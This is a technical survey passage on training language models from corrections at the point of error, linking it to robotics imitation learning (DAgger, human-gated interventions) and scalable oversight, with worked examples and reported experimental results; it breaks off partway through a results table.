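# Training language models from corrections at the point of error

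## What is a correction at the point of error, and why train on it?

Training from corrections at the point of error is a method for improving how a language model reasons. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning goes wrong, a supervisor looks for the first wrong step and writes a short replacement for it. Developers then train the model on the corrected text. The supervisor can be a person, a stronger model, or the same model with extra information that the model in training cannot see, such as a reference solution (a known correct solution).

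A small multiplication is enough to show the parts. Someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes:

1. 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4
2. 17 × 20 = 340
3. 17 × 4 = 58
4. 340 + 58 = 398

The right answer is 408. These four lines are the model's trace, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and each line is a step. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Line 3 is the point of error, the first step that is wrong and leads the attempt to fail. Line 4 adds correctly, but its total is wrong because it uses the result of line 3. The usual reason for correcting only the first error is that later errors are often consequences of earlier ones, and the model may never make them once someone has fixed the early step, as *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out.

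The supervisor's stepping in at line 3 is an intervention, and the new line, 17 × 4 = 68, is the correction. Lines 1 and 2 are the prefix, and everything after the correction is the suffix.

### Four ways to train on one wrong answer

A common way to train reasoning models is outcome-reward reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of worse-than-average attempts less likely, based on each attempt's advantage. Yang and colleagues write the advantage as the attempt's reward minus the average reward over all attempts at the same problem. Say the model tries 17 × 24 four times and gets the right answer, 408, three times. The average reward is 0.75, so the failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. This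 advantage applies to every step in the attempt, so training discourages lines 1 and 2, which are correct, along with line 3.

The same arithmetic has two worse consequences. If all four attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. On a set of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the groups of attempts contained no success when training began. A trace can also reach the right answer by luck. A model that writes 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58 has made two mistakes, but they add up to 408, so the reward reinforces both. The general problem is called credit assignment, which means working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to giving every step the same credit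 for the final result.

Behavior cloning instead trains the model to copy complete expert demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a given text more likely under the model. An expert might write 17 × 24 = 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408. This solution is correct but never computes 17 × 4, so training on it does little about the mistake the model actually makes. The model also has to copy unrelated choices, like the detour through 25. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of full demonstrations. Many valid solutions usually exist, and training on one of them narrows what the model will write, especially when the demonstrations are few.

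With step labels, the supervisor goes back to the failed trace and marks lines 1 and 2 as correct and line 3 as wrong. This assigns credit and blame to the right steps, but the labels don't include what the model should have written, so it still has to find 68 by trial and error. That hardly matters for a one-line product, but in a long proof, finding a better step may be most of the work.

A correction supplies the better step. The developers use supervised fine-tuning again, but the text is now mostly the model's own, with 17 × 4 = 68 where the model had put 58. In the version that Yakovleva and colleagues use, training reduces this quantity, averaged over many failed traces:

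loss = −log π(correction | prefix)

π(correction | prefix) is the probability the model gives to the correction, given the problem and lines 1 and 2. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If it rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so making 68 more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, including 58. The formula leaves out line 4, which the model writes itself using addition it could already do.

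Researchers call text on-policy when the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. A corrected trace is on-policy except for a few words, while the expert's solution is entirely off-policy. Robotics researchers had a similar idea much earlier with an algorithm called DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner's own behavior leads to.

### Step labels and written feedback

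*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known work on step labels. People read a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step, partly to limit the work of labeling. When a final answer can't be easily checked, judging whether a solution is correct already involves looking for its first mistake, so marking the mistake's location takes almost no extra work. Stopping there also allowed a fair comparison between step labels and a final grade, because the two carry the same information for a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake for an incorrect one.

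These labels trained a process reward model, separate from the model that solved the problems, to estimate whether each step is correct. For the test, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The picks were right on 78.2% of a sample of test problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, they were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues think step labels did better because they make credit assignment easier. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found about the same final accuracy with either kind of supervision on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the amount of labeling.

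An appendix to the same paper describes something close to the correction method. In a first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people could write their own next step if every step the model offered was bad. The attempt then continued from a good step, but it often got stuck in reasonable-sounding steps that made little progress, or kept producing errors that needed constant human attention. The researchers dropped the practice. They never trained the solver on the human-written steps, so this is weak evidence about what such training would do, but it does show that the model can go wrong again after a good step.

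Later work mostly tried to get the labels without human annotators. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move toward automatic labels and, more recently, toward using formal verification tools to judge steps. Labels on parts of an output have also helped outside mathematics. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues trained translation models on texts in which annotators had marked the faulty parts, and got better translations than from fine-tuning on whole texts filtered for quality.

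Written feedback gives more information than a label because it includes how to fix the error. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of feedback on short Python programming tasks. They asked people to write what was wrong with programs that had failed automatic tests and how to fix them. One program summed a whole list instead of every other element, and the feedback was to slice the list in steps of two before summing. A second model rewrote the programs using the feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rewrites that passed the tests.

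That last stage used only 78 rewritten programs. The model's success rate on a single try rose from 26% before any training to 36%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's reference programs for the same tasks gave 22%, worse than no training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reference programs were too unlike what the model would write, and they did find more programs among them to which the model assigned very low probability. When a language model of the time wrote the feedback and the rewrites, the success rate was 25% at best. The method is not quite correction at the point of error, since the second model could rewrite the entire program, but it does start from the model's own failure, add a specific remark about it, and train on the repaired text.

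Yakovleva and colleagues published the newest head-to-head comparison of these approaches in November 2026. They tested whether a model obeyed instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason only in capitals or in a particular language. The untrained model complied 13% of the time. Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole trace raised this to 64%. Training the model to copy complete responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised it to 92%, but accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 61% to 43%. Training on corrections that the researchers kept renewing as the model changed raised compliance to 97%, with mathematics at 59%. This is a strong result for corrections, but a large reservation is that a short script can spot errors such as a lowercase letter. Spotting a bad inference is a different task, which intervention training, the method of Yang and colleagues, attempts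 for mathematics.

### Why the method might suit scalable oversight

Chen and colleagues called their method "a weak version of scalable oversight". Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that they cannot fully do or check themselves. Researchers usually cite the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which concerns systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task requires. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. It would then be very hard to tell whether the model was doing what its developers intended. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable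 oversight protocols in production.

Chen and colleagues' idea was that overseers could improve a model by evaluating its output, without having to produce new solutions. But their overseers could have written the programs themselves, so it remained open whether this works when overseers can't. There are two reasons to think corrections might help in that case.

One reason to train on corrections is cost, since they are short. In the work of Yang and colleagues, corrections were typically under 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the full rollouts averaged nearly 7,000. An earlier version of that work, *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, argues that feedback on one step is much cheaper to get than a complete reasoning trace. That difference matters a lot if expert time is scarce.

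But a supervisor who only has to write a correction still has to read everything before the error. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, so a supervisor would usually have to read at least fifty correct steps before finding anything to correct. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes step labels as the gold standard for credit assignment, but also as expensive, because an expert or a formal checker must go through every step. Chen and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per example, at $23 per example, writing feedback and a minimal fix, even though the tasks were beginner-level and the annotators were told to choose a program that looked easy to correct.

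The other reason is that checking may be easier than solving. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation. A model solving a problem has to discover a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, while a model checking a solution only has to judge whether each existing step holds. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a large literature has repeatedly found that verification is typically easier. If so, a supervisor could correct work that it could not have produced, which is what scalable oversight requires.

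It's not clear how far this carries over to language models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that they remain weak at verifying their own answers, and that training them to solve problems better does not make them correspondingly better at checking. A correction also requires some solving, because after finding the bad step the supervisor must write a good one. Someone who can see that 58 is wrong can probably produce 68, but a mathematician who sees that the approach taken in a proof is hopeless may not know which approach would have worked.

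### Two reasons for doubt

The more basic worry is that the supervisor may not be able to find the error at all. In much of the research, the supervisor has a reference solution and can compare the trace with it line by line. That is a reasonable way to build training data, but scalable oversight is about situations where the supervisor has no such solution. Bowman and colleagues recommend a much stricter experimental design, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model with more knowledge than they have. The non-experts may not use any help from experts, which rules out reference solutions and anything else experts have already written. Experts take part only at the end, to judge the result.

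The errors that matter may be the hardest to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Models can help find their own errors. Samanta and colleagues had a model identify the first bad step in its own failed traces and try again from just before it. This improved training, though they describe the model's choice of step as an imperfect guide.

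The other worry is what the model learns from being corrected. Suppose the supervisor catches line 3 every time and the model stops writing 58. The model may have learned to carry the 2 from 7 × 4 = 28, which would also help with 27 × 4, or it may have learned only that 68 comes after "17 × 4 =". The loss on the corrected line falls by the same amount in both cases, so a low loss is not evidence that the model learned to carry. The model could also develop reliance, meaning that it does well with the supervisor's help but worse when the help stops. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to test the model on new problems without a supervisor.

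## Why do robots trained only on good examples fail, and what do corrections change?

The main argument for corrections comes from robotics and starts with a weakness of behavior cloning, in which a program learns by copying a person. Suppose a person drives for an hour while a computer records the camera images and the steering, and a program then learns to predict the steering from the images. The person drives well, so nearly every image shows the road from the middle of the lane. When the program drives, it steers slightly wrong on some bend and the car drifts toward the edge. The recording has hardly any images from there and no example of steering back, so the program's next steering command is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further.

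Researchers use the term covariate shift for the gap between the situations in a model's training data and those that the model's own behavior brings about. A driving program has this problem because its mistakes affect what its camera shows a moment later, whereas mistaking a dog for a cat has no effect on which photograph a sorting program is given next.

Standard tests can miss the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving program that receives its own previous action as an input. In recordings of human driving, a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the program may learn to repeat whatever it just did. It will do well on new recordings, where the previous action was always a person's. On the road, if the program brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and the car keeps braking.

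### How fast the errors add up

The standard analysis is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which introduced DAgger. Suppose a task takes T steps, and ε is the chance that the learner picks the wrong action at a step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. The loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, a learner whose mistakes didn't affect later steps would make Tε = 1 mistake per attempt on average.

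In the worst case, the first mistake takes the learner somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, and the damage is at most T wrong steps. There are T steps where this could happen, so:

expected mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

In the example, T²ε is 100, the same as the number of steps in the task, so the bound doesn't rule out a mistake at every step. The exact expected number of mistakes in this worst case is about 37. The quadratic growth is easier to see in short tasks. With the same ε, a 10-step task has 0.53 expected mistakes and a 20-step task has 1.97, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

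Real problems needn't be this bad, but some are close. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program is trained to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. When the program has to use its own predictions instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for ε = 0.01.

Corrections change the calculation because the learner can now train on situations that it reaches itself. Let ε be the error rate in those situations, and compare two attempts. In one, the learner acts for 30 steps and then there is a takeover, meaning that the expert controls the task from that moment on. In the other, the takeover comes after 31 steps. The attempts differ only in who chooses the 31st action. Most of the time the learner picks what the expert would have picked, and the change costs nothing. With probability ε it picks something else, and the extra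 cost is at most u, the cost of one mistake to an expert who then takes over. Getting from an attempt that is all expert to one that is all learner takes T such changes, so:

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

If an expert can always bring the car back to the middle of the lane within three steps, u is about 3 and the bound is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3 mistakes. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u is about 100 and the bound is 100 again. Training on corrections improves the guarantee only to the extent that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

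The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of corrections, because the two bounds use different values of ε. The learner encounters more varied situations than the expert, so a simple model that errs 1% of the time in the middle of the lane may err more often when it must also handle the edges.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a way to get a low error rate in the learner's own situations. It works like this:

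1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner and the expert attempt the task together. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and the learner acts otherwise.
3. The expert labels every situation in that attempt with the right action, including the situations where the learner acted.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the learner on the whole collection.
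5. They lower β and go back to step 2. After the last round they keep the version of the learner that does best on validation data.

The expert takes some of the actions because an early learner makes so many mistakes that it ends up in places a better one would never visit, and labels for those places are of little use later. A typical schedule starts with β, the expert's share of the actions, at 1 and halves it each round. The guarantee only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best in practice. In Super Mario Bros., halving β did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Reducing β by only a tenth each round delayed learning considerably.

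The other game was a kart race on a track that floats in space, so steering errors can end in a fall. A person supplied the steering labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. A learner that only copied the person's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all much alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen. Similarly, the expert in Mario was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner that copied it would get stuck right up against one, where it had no example of what to do.

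The guarantee has several requirements. The expert must be able to give the right action in any situation the learner gets into, however strange. Training must run for many rounds, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to u × T, although twenty were enough for these games. Mistakes must be recoverable, or u is too large for the bound to help. The learner must also be able to do well on all the collected situations at once.

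### When are demonstrations enough?

The T² bound describes the worst case, and more recent theory suggests that it matters less often than researchers had assumed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions the cost of behavior cloning need not grow with the length of the task at all. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and show that with probability 1 − δ:

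shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns on average than the expert. R is the most reward one attempt can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The bound doesn't include T, so with 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 8.5% of R whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

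The proof works by counting whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they go through the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the attempt is the same whichever of them is in control. An attempt with no disagreement earns what the expert would earn, and any other attempt loses at most R. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of any disagreement falls as demonstrations are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on T. This is consistent with the older bound, where the T² comes from holding ε at 0.01 while the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from, and under these conditions ε shrinks enough to make up for the extra length.

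If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when u is small. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method of asking the expert during training can improve on this for every set of policies.

The result needs four conditions:

- One of the policies the learner can represent is exactly the expert's.
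- Training uses the log loss, −log π(action | situation), which has the same form as the loss on corrections in the previous section.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as opposed to a separate policy for each.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's behavior varies, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n, though asking the expert during training doesn't fix that either.

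In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make behavior cloning noticeably worse. But errors did increase with length in a text task where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this increase to the expert's policy, which becomes more complicated as the sequences get longer.

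The first condition is often doubtful for robots. A human driver can see and hear things that the robot's sensors miss, so no policy based on those sensors can match the driver exactly. The kart's steering program was linear and worked from images of 25 by 19 pixels, so it probably couldn't match the human driver exactly either. When the learner can't represent the expert, some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and the effect of that error can again grow with the length of the task.

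Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which corrections help for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a poor first move is easy to fix on the second step. A learner with only demonstrations has to master the first move, while one that gets corrections can learn the fix instead. They call the example somewhat contrived, but similar cases may well be common when an expert's style is more complicated than the task requires.

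Spencer and colleagues had already sorted problems in much the same way. In their easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, and collecting more demonstrations solves the problem. They found that the usual benchmarks for copying experts were all of this kind, which helps explain why behavior cloning did so well on them. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert and gets into situations the expert never visits. Errors can then grow with T² unless the expert is available during training.

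Spencer and colleagues place a "Goldilocks" regime between these, where the learner is still imperfect but the demonstrations include at least a few examples of every situation it will reach. If the learner reaches any situation at most C times as often as the expert does, behavior cloning makes at most T × C × u × ε mistakes, which is 15 in the running example with C = 5 and u = 3. They show that a good simulator can remove the factor C without any more help from the expert, and they suspect that many real problems fall in this regime.

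So corrections are most useful when the learner can't fully copy the expert and the expert's own behavior doesn't include the situations where the learner needs help. A long task alone isn't enough to justify collecting them.

### Letting a person decide when to step in

People find it hard to supply corrections in the form that DAgger needs. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a robot choosing 20 actions a second produces 600 situations to label in half a minute. For each one, a person would have to estimate the exact movement the arm should have made.

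Labeling live, during the attempt, is also hard because people steer by watching how the car responds. Under DAgger, the learner is often in control, so the car doesn't respond to them. When control switches randomly between the person and the learner, the steering seems to lag, and people start to overcorrect.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, lets a person decide when to take over from the learner. The learner drives until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe situation. The person then takes uninterrupted control, brings the car back to safety, and hands it back to the learner. Only the person's actions during these interventions go into the dataset. The developers retrain the learner on everything collected so far before the next round.

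Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert labels, and then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behavior cloning or ordinary DAgger, measured by how often the car hit something or left the road. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when β was low and the person had less control, and the researchers suspect this was because the quality of the labels had dropped. In the last human-gated round, the car needed so little help that they collected fewer labels than planned.

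The person no longer labels every situation, so the guarantee for DAgger doesn't carry over directly. If the person misses a problem, the dataset gets no correction for it. Kelly and colleagues say their method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't quickly recognize and react to an unsafe situation. The errors that matter for scalable oversight may not be as easy to recognize as a car leaving its lane.

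### What recent robots gained from corrections

Human-gated corrections are now routine enough that *SteerUMI* (2026) uses HG-DAgger as its conventional baseline. There is also fairly direct evidence that corrections are a better use of an expert's time than more demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues found this on two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a hole and loading a coffee machine, with the same amount of data in each condition. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of interventions gave better results than additional full demonstrations across seven tasks. The best version, which automatically switches control between the robot and the operator, raised average success by 49.1 percentage points.

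A few corrections can substantially improve a robot's performance. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses them to guide a robot's choices without changing its policy. Average success over four tasks rose from 69% to 78.5% with ten intervention episodes per task and to 90.5% with fifty, though the last ten episodes added only 1.5 points.

The best-known recent system is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a program that judges from camera images whether the task succeeded. The robot then practices by reinforcement learning, with success as its reward, while a person watches and can briefly take control with a 3D mouse. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms, and assembling a shelf.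 Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on nearly every task, and in all 10 on the complete shelf.

Luo and colleagues made two comparisons that help to separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of reinforcement learning. In one, they removed the corrections and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, though it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. In the other, they kept the corrections and removed the reinforcement learning, using HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. Success averaged 49.7%. (That average includes two tasks where stepping in was impractical and the comparison robot learned from demonstrations alone.)

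The harder tasks seem to have needed both corrections and practice for a reward. Supervised fine-tuning of language models on corrected traces may have the same limit as the HG-DAgger version, because in both the learner only copies. Luo and colleagues argue that copying ties the robot to the quality of the person's corrections, whereas a robot that also practices for a reward can find better movements on its own. Their robots finished in 5.4 seconds on average, while the comparison robots took 9.6.

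The intervention rate, the share of time steps in an episode when the person is in control, fell to 0% during training with HIL-SERL. It did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. Because the person's help often led to success, HG-DAgger's success rate during training was probably higher than the robot would have achieved alone. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports a similar fall in the intervention rate, to near zero, on five tasks.

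However, the intervention rate can fall before the robot has learned much, because operators may step in less by design. Operators of HIL-SERL step in often at the start and deliberately less later on. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) sets out an explicit procedure of this kind, in which the operator performs the whole task for the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore by itself after a severe error, and performs the whole task again only after five failures in a row. The success rate in separate test trials is better evidence that the robot can do the task alone.

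Corrections have a smaller role in the work of the company Physical Intelligence. Its paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an operator who can step in. A second model learns to estimate how far each moment is from success. The developers use these estimates to mark actions as positive if they led to more progress than expected and negative if they did not, and the robot's model trains on all of the actions with their marks. When the robot is at work, its model receives the "positive" mark as an input so that it produces the better kind of action.

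The robot practiced assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 with interventions. The number of boxes it finished per hour dropped after the first round, but after the second it was double the starting rate. The robot then folded and labeled boxes within the time limit about 90% of the time. These results come from both kinds of attempts together, so they don't show how much the corrections added. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections.

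Amin and colleagues think corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and for getting the robot to try things it wouldn't otherwise try. "In contrast to theory", they don't expect corrections alone to be enough, because stepping in disrupts the attempt, operators are inconsistent, and corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed.

Their system nevertheless marks every human correction as positive, which they say is reasonable if experts always give good ones. *Q-OIL* (2026) tests that assumption. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. All of them knew how to operate robots remotely, and they tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the one the robot had been about to take in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

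## Do language models suffer from the same problem?

In robotics, covariate shift happens because a robot's mistakes change its state, which is everything about its situation that affects what it should do next. A car's state includes its position and speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the model's state, which is the problem and everything the model has already written. When the model in the multiplication example wrote 17 × 4 = 58, the 58 became part of its input for the next line.

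Many models also work as agents, which use tools such as a file editor over many turns. The state then includes whatever the tools returned. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state at turn t as:

state = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, each a is an action by the model (its reasoning and its use of a tool), and each o is the result. If an agent edits the wrong file, the mistake changes the code and stays in the record that the agent reads before every later action.

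Text differs from driving in two ways. A car that gets back to the middle of the lane is in a familiar situation again, but a model that fixes a mistake still has the mistake in its input. However, a supervisor can undo a mistake in text, unlike a skid, by cutting the trace off just before the wrong line and writing a better one.

A model can learn to avoid an error or to recover from it. Changing the model's 58 to 68 teaches it to avoid the error, because the corrected trace no longer has an error in it. Most of the experiments below teach the model to recover, which is closer to steering back from the edge of the road.

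### Do a model's errors lead to more errors?

Researchers disagreed about this well before today's models. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. To test whether it makes errors accumulate, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave models long prefixes of shuffled or random words. If errors accumulate, the continuations should have been badly garbled, but they still had basic language structure. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues found that errors do accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text, does not reflect this. Both findings could be right, since a text can stay grammatical while getting worse in other ways.

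Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled test. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old error forward couldn't by itself lower the score.

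Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but even these were less accurate when it contained errors.

Models that reason before answering were an exception. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to do this were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for success instead of continuing a pattern. Or the model may benefit from working out each turn afresh, because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The second reason wouldn't apply inside a single long trace, where all the earlier reasoning stays in the input, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to errors in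 their own traces.

There is also some evidence about how models respond to correction. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a small model numbered the records in a ledger for 8,000 steps without a counting error. Serval then added 10 to a number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When Serval put the true count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Results on whether a single reminder is enough were inconclusive.

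### When an expert finishes the student's work

These tasks are artificial, and most of the errors in them were planted. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for covariate shift in real software work, where an agent may need up to 80 turns to find and fix a bug. They call the model being trained the student and the stronger model the expert.

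To measure the gap between the student and the expert, the researchers had each model attempt the same ten problems 50 times. After every turn, they used another model to convert the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content. They then calculated the distance between the student's and the expert's histories. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between the expert's own attempts stayed very low.

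The students in this test had already trained on the expert's demonstrations, so behavior cloning had not closed the gap. But ten problems is a small sample, and the distance includes harmless differences in approach as well as mistakes. The distance shows that the students end up in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't measure how much this hurts their work.

The training method addresses that second question. The student starts a task, and at a randomly chosen point within the first 30 turns, the expert takes over for the rest of the task. Nobody tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the finished code passes the project's tests, the researchers train the student on the expert's part, with the student's own turns as context. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. This method doesn't correct the student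 at the point of error, because the takeover point is random and nobody looks for the student's first mistake.

The researchers tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. The student had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Extra training for the student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
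| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

A student trained on an even mix of takeovers and demonstrations did better than one trained on 3,000 demonstrations, with about a third less data. It solved 23 more problems than a student trained on 2,000 demonstrations, which is nearly the same amount of data. These differences are fairly small. Three percentage points is 15 problems out of 500, and the standard error of the difference would also be about three points if the two results were independent. The 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from takeovers than from demonstrations, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

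Training on the student's own text was not enough. When the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful attempts, with no expert involved, its performance fell sharply. Passing the tests also did not guarantee quality. In some passing attempts, the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These were under 4% of the attempts for the larger student, but leaving them in the training data reduced its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

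Lauffer and colleagues say their method lacks DAgger's guarantee on how fast mistakes add up, because the situations it collects are only partly the student's own. When the expert takes over, only its first action responds to a history written entirely by the student. Its later actions respond partly to its own work, in situations the student might never have reached. The student also changes as it trains, so the collected attempts become less typical of what it would do now. Collecting new attempts in several rounds would help.

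The advantage of a takeover is that it produces finished work that the tests can check. In ordinary DAgger, the expert supplies one action for each situation, and it isn't clear how to test a single action.

### Applying DAgger turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original algorithm and treated each turn as one step. Either the expert or the student, chosen at random, took each turn, and the student's share grew over successive rounds. The expert labeled every turn. The students were 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

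The strongest existing method in their comparison was on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains with an analogy to chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and learning only whether you won. Copying demonstrations is like watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions a beginner does. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a stronger player grades every move.

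In practice, the student writes an attempt, and the stronger model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The penalty for a token is:

penalty = log π_student(token | text so far) − log π_expert(token | text so far)

Suppose the student gave 58 a probability of 0.6 and the expert would have given it 0.01. The penalty is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. The wrong total on the next line gets almost no penalty, because both the student and the expert would be very likely to write 398 after 340 and 58. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, the penalties fall on the phrases that lead the student astray and not on its wrong final answer. So the method puts much of the penalty near the point of error without anyone having to locate the error first.

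The penalty is based on the expert's rating of the student's token, whereas DAgger gives the student the expert's own action as a target. DAgger also works when the expert is a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome-reward reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
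| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
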